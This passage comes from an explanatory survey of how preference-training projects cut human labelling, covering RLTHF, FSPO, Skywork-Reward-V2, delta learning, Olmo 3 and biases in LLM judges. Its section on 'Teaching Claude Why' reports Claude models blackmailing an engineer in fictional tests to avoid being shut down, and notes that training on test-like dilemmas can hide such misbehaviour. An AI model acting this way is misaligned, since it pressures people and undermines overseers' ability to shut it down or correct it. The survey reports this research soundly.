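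An experiment could separate the two by training six versions of the same model online. Each version would combine one of three ways of choosing pairs (random choice, ensemble variance or reward gap) with one of two ways of learning from them (DPO on the labelled pairs, or a reward model that scores further pairs). The researchers would compare the versions after 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 labels, using a judge that supplied none of the labels, and track benchmark accuracy. In the more stable settings of *Random Is Hard to Beat*, win rates often varied by about three points between runs. With that much variation, reliably detecting a three-point advantage would take about 16 runs of each version.

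## Studies with real annotators and users

Simulated annotators supplied the labels in almost every test of active selection described so far. Other experiments used human labels, usually collected before the experiment began. Replaying stored labels preserves people's mistakes and differences in taste, but it limits a method to pairs that someone has already labelled. It also can't show whether annotators get tired, change their standards or struggle with the pairs a method selects.

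### 700 choices for a robot, 5,500 for a video game

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports an early and influential experiment with live annotators. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. A reward model was trained on these choices while reinforcement learning trained the agents to earn the reward it predicted. Most annotators were contractors, who took three to five seconds per choice.

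With 700 human choices per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, which the simulator could calculate. The Atari experiments used 5,500 choices per game, and results varied. On Qbert, the player trained on human choices never beat the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, by making 900 choices themselves in under an hour.

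Christiano and colleagues also trained on the same tasks with a simulated annotator that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, which allows a rare comparison between human and simulated labels. On most robotics tasks, human labels were between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful. On many Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. These ratios are rough because each result with human labels comes from a single run. They also don't imply that a label-equivalent saving would be smaller with human annotators, because the random baseline would need more human labels too.

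To choose which clips to show, the researchers drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. This active selection did worse than random choice on some tasks, but that comparison used simulated labels, 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. Although the experiment also had live annotators, the researchers did not use their labels to compare the two methods.

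In the same simulated tests, collecting all the labels at the start of training worked badly. The Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Labelling the player's behaviour as it changed during training would have revealed this problem.

### Sending people the labels a model probably got wrong

A developer with both an LLM judge and human annotators can decide pair by pair which of them should supply the label. This is called routing, and it saves human labels if there is a cheap way to predict where the judge is wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) makes that prediction with a reward model:

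1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a written description of the task.
2. A reward model learns from those labels and then scores both answers in every pair.
3. The method ranks the pairs by the score of the answer GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other answer. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right.
4. It reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
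5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the machine labels that look most reliable. The process then returns to step 3.

If the reliable labels start at a gap of 2, the method reverses labels with gaps below −2 and sends people the pairs just above −2. The reward model can find GPT-4o's mistakes even though it was trained on them, because it learns the general pattern in the labels, which the mistakes often don't fit.

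Xu and colleagues tested the method on 161,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 93,000 from TL;DR. It used human labels for about 9,700 pairs (6%) in the first set and about 6,500 (7%) in the second. Nobody labelled pairs during the experiment; the method looked up a stored label for each pair it selected. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO beat its starting version, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

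| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling on both datasets with nominally 14 to 17 times fewer human labels. Those labels were essential. In a related test that began with labels from the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the reward model reached 87.7% accuracy on HH-RLHF with human labels, but five rounds without them raised its accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

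The main weakness is that the "human" labels came partly from a model. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which changed a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF and a fifth of those in TL;DR. Each of the 9,700 labels therefore contained information from all 161,000 original labels. The correction made a large difference on HH-RLHF, where training on every original label gave a win rate of only 51.0%.

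They made the correction because human errors tend to fall on the same hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. A real project would have the same problem but no large labelled set to solve it with. Routing helps only if people are more reliable than the judge on the pairs they receive, and the correction made the human labels on those pairs more reliable than they really were.

The comparison with random choice also provides little evidence about selection. If GPT-4o mislabels a quarter of the pairs, human labels on a random 6% correct only about 1.5% of the dataset. RLTHF also repeats its human labels and leaves out doubtful machine labels, while the random baseline, as described, does neither. Without those two steps, RLTHF reached only 75.8% in the five-round test. Treating randomly chosen pairs the same way would show how much the selection contributes.

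Xu and colleagues also did not train a model on the 9,700 human labels alone. Ordinary training might have come close to its best result with far fewer than 161,000 labels, and the real saving would then be much smaller than 14-fold. Even 6,500 labels is well above the thousand-label baseline.

RLTHF includes a check that would suit a project of any size. Before paying for the main batch, the user reviews a few of the labels that look most reliable, fewer than one pair in a thousand. If people disagree with even those, the instructions to the judge need rewriting before any pairs are routed.

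### From synthetic users to real people

A user won't label thousands of pairs, but might label ten. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), short for few-shot preference optimization, does most of the training in advance on synthetic users. Each training example contains several labelled pairs from one user, followed by a new question with an answer that user would prefer and one they would reject. The model learns to infer the user's preferences from these pairs. For a real user, the labelled pairs go into the prompt and the model's weights stay the same.

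The synthetic users were 1,500 written descriptions that began with an age, a gender and a location. A language model chose between answers on each user's behalf. Often a description gave no reason to prefer either answer, for instance when the question was about restaurants and the description didn't mention diet. In those cases the model chose at random and added a line to the description to keep later choices consistent. This cut the average uncertainty of a label from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where 0.69 means both answers are equally likely.

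In a live test with real users, 50 people recruited through Prolific, a site that finds participants for studies, each labelled nine pairs and then compared two answers to each of 11 new questions. They preferred the personalized answer to one from the original Llama 3.2 3B model 68.2% of the time, and to one from a version fine-tuned on answers from the synthetic dataset 72.3% of the time. The table compares the 68.2% figure with results on synthetic users, for whom GPT-4o judged the answers.

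| Who the users were | What the model knew about each user | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Nothing (ordinary preference training) | 72.4% |
| Synthetic | Eight labelled pairs | 82.6% |
| Synthetic | Eight labelled pairs and a description it inferred from them | 90.3% |
| 50 real people | Nine labelled pairs | 68.2% |

The model had trained only on synthetic users, but a little over half of its advantage carried over to real ones, which is encouraging. Its win rate was about 33 points above 50% with synthetic users and 18 points above 50% with real users.

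It is less clear that the nine labels produced the lead. Ordinary preference training on the synthetic data, without information about the individual, won 72.4% of comparisons for synthetic users. FSPO scored 72.1% with four labelled pairs per user, so the personal labels made a visible difference only somewhere between four and eight pairs. The human study did not include this baseline, and its 68.2% may come largely from generally better answers. A simple check would have been to put another person's nine labels in the prompt.

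Better evidence that a few labels can capture personal taste comes from the stored human feedback in PRISM. After training on PRISM, FSPO predicted held-out choices with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences. However, Singh and colleagues had no good way to test whether FSPO also wrote better answers for those users.

Nine yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 512 kinds of user, so the model must already have learned which tastes tend to go together. It learned this from about 360,000 synthetic preferences. A developer needs to create them only once, but stereotypes in the data could affect what the model infers about every new user.

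The human study was also narrow. It used recommendation-style questions, kept both answers to about 250 words, removed special formatting and matched the number of suggestions. These controls prevented an answer from winning just because it was longer, but they also excluded differences in length and format, on which people's preferences often differ.

### Human and model labels on the same comments

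*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model labels more directly, but for classification rather than preferences. The task was to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments, and the selection experiments later reused those labels.

Hakimi and colleagues tried four selection rules, including entropy sampling and BALD, on four classifiers with ten random seeds each. Each experiment began with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. They conclude that no rule reliably beat random choice. Entropy sampling had a slight edge, with the best average score over the labelling run in 11 of 12 comparisons. With human labels, it ended ahead of random choice on all four classifiers, by 0.2 to 2.6 points of F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed cases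 and false alarms.

The gain may have been small because a language model had already filtered the pool to comments about immigration, so random choice wasted few labels on irrelevant ones. A team that writes its prompts for one narrow task creates a similar pool and might also gain little from choosing what to label.

Switching to model labels saved far more money. The 3,800 human training labels cost $316. GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments for about $4, and the resulting classifiers did about as well or better. It labelled the whole pool of about 25,000 comments for $28. Classifiers trained on those labels scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than the ones trained on human labels for three of the four types, and 2.2 points lower for the fourth.

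Only one person labelled each training comment, while the majority of at least three people decided each test label. Model labels may have done better than human ones because GPT-5.2 was closer to the majority than a single crowdworker was.

Its mistakes were also more systematic. GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 both marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points depending on the model and settings. More labels from either model would repeat this error, which would have gone unnoticed without the human test labels.

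Task wording had a large effect on people too. In a pilot with one broad question, agreement among crowdworkers was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. For a small seed set, a clearer question may help more than a better selection rule, at almost no cost.

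### How often people disagree about a pair

Disagreement is common on preference pairs as well. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured it in existing labels from two collections. In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, people preferred opposite answers on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer, the figure was 24%. Both figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, people strongly preferred opposite answers.

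In MultiPref, 26% of judgments were ties, which *ResponseRank* discards. At that rate, a project that discards ties must pay for about 1,360 judgments to get 1,000 usable labels.

Carelessness explains only a minority of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues read samples of them and found that differences in length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, though a case could have several causes. Differences in format played a part in 20% and 32%, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of cases in both datasets. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or treated as minor, played a part in 14% and 24%. Much of this disagreement cannot be removed when one model serves everyone.

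Reward model scores often don't reflect disagreement among annotators. On MultiPref, a large Skywork model gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 84% when the annotators agreed, and still 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie. Methods such as CW-PO and RLTHF, which rely on a machine label when the scores are far apart, may therefore train on matters of taste as if one answer were clearly better.

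Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 20% of such ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points when only the wording of the request changed.

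These figures come from stored ratings, not choices between two answers. They probably overstate how often people would reverse a comparison, because a person whose ratings drift can still rank two answers the same way each time. A team could measure how often its own annotators reverse a comparison by mixing 50 repeated pairs into the labelling.

Removing inconsistent annotators can shift the overall judgments. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is unknown whether leaving them out would improve a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so a project can't easily screen for inconsistency in advance.

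### What a few labellers can represent

Two or three annotators are enough when their own judgment is the standard. If a magazine wants a model to write in its house style, for example, the model should learn its editors' preferences. The main risk is that the editors disagree, and having all of them label the same 50 pairs would show whether they do.

A few people are a poor sample of the public, however many labels they give. In the earlier example, users split 60 to 40 in favour of short answers. If three random users label a seed set, there is a 35% chance that most of them prefer long answers, and collecting another thousand labels from the same three doesn't change that. With 25 labellers the chance falls to 15%, and with 101 to about 2%.

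Survey statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how much is lost when each person gives many answers:

effective number of labels = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of labels, m is the number from each person, and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. If ρ is only 0.05, a thousand labels from five people are equivalent to about 91 independent labels, and a thousand from 100 people to about 690. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to training a reward model. It still suggests that a project aimed at the general public should recruit more people and ask each for fewer labels.

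A small panel can easily miss small groups of users. A random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5% of users. Having several people label each pair and keeping the majority's choice doesn't solve this. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups.

The answers shown to labellers also limit which preferences they can express. Someone who wants a blunt reply can't choose one if the model has written two polite ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that ordinary sampling produces answers too alike for a model to learn many common preferences. Its dataset therefore uses deliberately varied answers to 2,582 prompts, and at least ten people labelled the answers to each prompt. A small project can vary its answers in the same way without paying for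 more labels.

It also helps to record who gave each label, which methods like FSPO need to learn individual tastes. With those records and some pairs labelled by several people, a developer can tell whether a mixed result comes from two groups with steady but opposite tastes or from people who keep changing their minds. The developer can offer users a setting or train a personalized model if tastes are steady, but it is better to ask a clearer question if people keep changing their minds.

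## What developers report from released models and production systems

Few of the research experiments so far had to produce a model fit for release. Skywork AI, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Google and Anthropic have described how they prepared large training sets for their own systems with little or no new human labelling. Their reports describe what went into a finished system, but only a comparison that changes one component at a time can show where a saving came from. Developers also choose what to publish, so methods that failed in production may go unreported.

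### Human checks behind 26 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained the models on the 26 million that passed its checks. Language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds. Each round worked as follows:

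1. People verify the labels on some pairs, and LLM judges label others.
2. A reward model learns from the judges' labels and is then tested on the human ones.
3. For each human-labelled pair, the method finds similar unchecked pairs. It takes eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer, four if it chose the right one with 60% confidence, and one if it did so with 95% confidence.
4. LLM judges label these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

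The human labels therefore show where the reward model is weak and guide the judges in labeling those areas. (RLTHF instead sends people the pairs that a judge probably got wrong.) In the second stage, two reward models, one trained only on human-verified labels, check the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. When the better first-stage model disagrees with a pair's existing label, LLM judges decide.

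Liu and colleagues put the human-verified set at fewer than 500,000 pairs, which is small only in comparison with 26 million. They also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Even 80,000 is 80 times the thousand-label baseline. At their estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, 80,000 to 120,000 labels would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

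The released 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven tests for reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. An experiment on the first stage separates the effect of human checking from the effect of having so much data, which this comparison does not. The table shows average test scores for reward models trained on the data collected up to each round.

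| Data | Unchecked | Checked by models only | Checked with human guidance | Human guidance, with wrong labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| After round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| After round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| After round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Without human guidance, eight rounds of checking gained only two points over leaving the data alone. Reversing labels helped only when people had guided the process. The model-only version with reversed labels ended at 74.5.

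The way people checked the pairs also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the starting score by 0.4 points, which is little evidence of a gain because the three sets of pairs in this test differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them. Annotators who also saw a description of what the user probably wanted raised the score by 1.1 points. With search engines, other language models and detailed rules for each kind of task, they raised it by 3.2. A small project could copy this more thorough checking on a smaller scale by spending more time on each label.

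Help from language models also makes the human contribution harder to count. Annotators made the final decision, but often after GPT-4o, Claude or another model had checked the facts or the code. These models had already been trained on large amounts of human feedback.

A label-equivalent saving can't be calculated either, because nobody trained the same model on growing numbers of randomly chosen human labels. One result suggests that much of the value came from the human labels. When people reviewed the filtering decisions of the reward model trained only on human labels, they agreed with 84% of its decisions to keep a pair and 88% of its decisions to reverse one. For the best model trained on judges' labels, the figures were 78% and 79%.

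The project's annotators also worked first on objective pairs with little room for controversy, and they discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The method may therefore work less well for matters of taste.

### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

Delta learning needs no labeling step. A developer has a larger and a smaller model answer the same prompt, and treats the larger model's answer as preferred. DeltaQwen, which uses the same rule, gave the best DPO score in the ActiveUltraFeedback study. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the preferred answer doesn't have to be better than what the model being trained can already write.

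A toy experiment shows how this is possible. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally put 5.9 bold section headings in an answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the number to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference resulted in 1.1 headings, and pairing answers that each had three headings left the number almost unchanged at 6.1. Imitation moves a model towards the example, while DPO moves it in the direction that separates the two examples and can move it far past both.

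Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression. A student model learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the ideal weights, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the stronger and weaker teacher, scaled to length 1, the average update moves the student in the direction θ_c − θ_r. Errors that the teachers share cancel out. The part of this direction that points towards the ideal weights has size α_c − α_r, which is positive even if both teachers are poor. The student can improve if

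(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where α₀ is the student's own cosine, and the overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is about 0.096 and the overlap must stay below 0.12. Teacher errors that point in random directions rarely line up with the student's when there are many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. Training must also stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

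The main experiment applied the idea to Tülu 3 8B, the open model that Melikidze and colleagues also used. It kept the starting model and prompts the same and changed only the preference pairs. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
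| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs, judged by GPT-4o | Several models, some with over 70 billion parameters | 63.0 |

The best of these simple datasets matched Tülu 3's own, for which GPT-4o's judgments had cost about $10,000. Neither dataset used new human labels, so the saving is on machine labels. The simple dataset also used a full-sized set of prompts (Tülu 3's has 271,000), so the result doesn't show how well a few hundred pairs would work. The starting model had already been trained on answers written by people and by GPT-4o.

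Model size was a fairly good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave a slightly lower average (62.9) than training on labels based on size. Widening the quality gap between the two answers helped until it reached about half a point on a five-point scale, after which results levelled off. But training Tülu to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made it worse. In those runs DPO lowered the probability of both answers, which Geng and colleagues suspect is harmful when even the rejected answer is better than the model's own.

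### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Ai2 used delta learning for its open Olmo 3 models. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 used 200,000 prompts to train the version that reasons at length before answering, with Qwen3 32B writing the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Ai2 chose this approach partly because there were too few open reasoning models to supply a judge with varied answers.

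A test on a 7-billion-parameter development version compared two ways of using the 32B model's answers. Further fine-tuning on them lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gains were mostly in mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and instruction-following fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The drop from fine-tuning is surprising because the 32B model, unlike the small Qwen models in the Tülu experiment, was much stronger than the student, with an average of 83.2.

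For its ordinary chat models, Ai2 combined delta-learning pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Its first attempt at judged pairs used a newer judge and better models to write the answers, but did worse than Ai2's older dataset. *Olmo 3* attributes this to a lack of contrast, since most of the answers were good. Ai2 then included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

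Larger models also write longer answers, so delta learning can teach a model to write longer answers as well as better ones. Ai2 limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in its chat data. The 7-billion-parameter chat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.8% to 43.3% in the preference stage, but that gain came from the whole recipe and can't be credited to delta learning alone.

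Other differences in style are harder to filter out. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if the larger model uses some feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the preferred answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make bullet points less predictive.

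Curci and colleagues then kept a set of prompts fixed and changed where the answers came from. Training on judged answers from many models raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.80 points, while training on answers from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 on average. They found the same pattern in six other models. For most of them, drawing answers from more models recovered part of the loss, even without a judge. This conflicts with the Tülu result, and the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Using several pairs of models seems a sensible precaution, though it may not stop a teacher model from passing on unrelated traits, such as the habit of agreeing with users examined in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

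### A few hundred expert labels for advertising safety

The largest saving that any of these developers announced was in classification. In August 2025, Google Research (2025) published a post on training models to recognize advertisements that break its rules. According to a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, replaced about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers.

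The method looks for advertisements near the boundary between two labels. A language model first labels a large pool of advertisements, and the method groups those under each label by similarity. Where a group labelled harmless overlaps with one labelled as breaking the rules, the method picks similar advertisements with opposite labels and sends them to experts. The model learns from the experts' answers, and the process repeats. Like entropy sampling, this focuses on uncertain cases, but drawing from many groups also keeps them varied.

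Google measured agreement between the model and the experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters when violations are rare. If 95% of advertisements are harmless, a model that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but has a κ of 0. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement was 55% to 65% higher with the expert labels than with the crowdworkers' labels. These percentages are relative, so a rise in κ from 0.40 to 0.64, for instance, would be a 60% gain.

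Going from 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450 is a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The 10,000-fold figure in the title is an upper limit for production systems, not the result of this experiment. The experiment changed both who gave the labels and which advertisements they labelled. Experts may apply the rules better than crowdworkers do, in which case a few hundred expert labels on random advertisements would have produced some of the gain. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so one can't tell how much the choice of advertisements contributed.

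Choosing which examples to label should help more here than it does with preferences. If 1% of advertisements break a rule, a random sample of 400 will include only about four violations. Experts applying a written policy also have a right answer to aim for, so their labels should be more predictable than preferences. For preferences, Mussmann and Liang's analysis suggested only about a twofold saving.

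### Reasons that carry over to new situations

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model learns from synthetic examples rather than how many labels it needs. It describes attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The training used demonstrations and documents instead of preference pairs. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

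| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with reasons for the behaviour | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

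Every example in the second row showed the model declining to misbehave, yet the rate of misbehavior fell by only a third. Adding the reasons for declining reduced it far more. The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma in those conversations and Claude only gave advice.

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas could therefore hide a problem without fixing it. Building synthetic preferences around a benchmark carries the same risk, and the obvious safeguard is to evaluate the model on a test that wasn't used to design the data.

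The quality of the synthetic answers mattered too. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also used the preference model from Claude's ordinary training to select good examples of the test-like dilemmas, but it worked worse than an LLM judge, probably because it was poor at identifying the right behaviour in such unfamiliar situations.

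In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. The released models fit the same explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This evidence is less conclusive because the two models differ in many other ways.

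Little of this required new human labels, since Claude wrote most of the material. But Claude had learned from human feedback, and people wrote the constitution that guided the rewriting. Anthropic also designed the training and the audits, so a test by an outside group would be stronger evidence that the improvement is general.

Documents can also change what models learn from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended principles, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models could end up with different values. With a small seed set, writing down the reasons behind the choices might therefore help determine what the model learns at a lower cost than buying more labels, though neither Anthropic study tested this with preference pairs.

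## Faults found in synthetic preference data

Skywork AI, Ai2 and Anthropic used language models to write or label most of their training data. A model tends to make similar mistakes, so they don't average out as the dataset grows. Researchers have measured several such faults, and the available remedies mostly reduce them rather than remove them.

### Features that judges overrate

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness too strongly. For each feature, a language model produced two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. The model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions contain the other changes that rewriting introduces. Three people compared each pair, and their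 majority vote served as the human preference.

The choices of four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than choosing at random. The models' strongest preference was for lists, which won 89.5% of comparisons. That preference is not in itself a fault, because people liked the lists nearly as much, and the conflict rate for lists was the lowest of the five features tested. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested as LLM judges, chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

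Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer used a list, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. The models seem to have amplified a mild bias in their training data. This evidence is indirect, and 54.4% looks too small to explain all of the models' preference for jargon, some of which may come from pretraining.

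The proposed correction adds training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. For jargon, GPT-4o adds jargon to the rejected answer in an existing pair where neither answer has much, and the original winner remains the winner. This requires no new human labels. After fine-tuning on such pairs, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed.

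| Feature | Change in conflict with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The results for lists and flattery got worse because these reward models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was weaker, so the correction moved them further from people's preferences. A developer should therefore compare the judge's preferences with people's on each feature before correcting any of them. The small improvement for length is disappointing because length grew most visibly when SPA trained a model on its own labels.

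### Preference leakage between related models

If the same model supplies the training data and grades the result, its preferences can affect both the training and the score. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the term for scores that are inflated because the judge is related to the source of the training data. The judge and the source may be the same model, one may have learned from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

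In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the large models compare the students' answers. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for both students, which here is also 20%.

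The table shows the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral as the student, averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and a harder benchmark called Arena-Hard.

| How the student learned, and who judged | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Imitated the judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Imitated answers from a model that had learned from the judge, on different prompts | 22.3% |
| Imitated answers from a close relative of the judge (such as GPT-4o, with GPT-4 Turbo judging) | 8.9% |
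| Imitated answers from a distant relative (such as GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo judging) | 2.8% |
| DPO on its own answers, labelled by the judge | 5.2% |
| Saw four of the judge's answers in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

Leakage depends on the models involved. It was practically zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether the student was Mistral or a larger Qwen model. Leakage was strongest on subjective questions and weakest on mathematics.

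These scores show that the judges disagree about whose student is better, but not which judge is wrong. In a test against human labels, which gives firmer evidence, GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from models related to it 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred their rivals' answers.

A small amount of leakage can noticeably inflate a label-equivalent saving. In the SPA experiments, ordinary DPO scored 9.03% with 2,000 labels and 11.37% with about 6,000. If a new method would score 9.03% without leakage using only 500 labels, its true saving is fourfold. If leakage raises its score by 5.2%, to 9.50%, it appears by linear interpolation to match DPO with about 2,800 labels, a 5.6-fold saving. If leakage raises the score by 23.6%, the apparent saving is 11-fold. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 5.2% and 23.6% are leakage scores from direct contests between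 two student models.

Leakage partly cancels out when the method and the baseline have the same relationship to the judge, as in the SPA experiments, where GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the grades. It inflates the measured label saving only if the method passes on more of the judge's preferences than ordinary training does. This is plausible for SPA, which uses 2,000 GPT-4 labels to produce 28,000 more pairs in its first two rounds, but nobody has measured it. SPA's lead nearly vanished on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also graded, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of SPA's gain.

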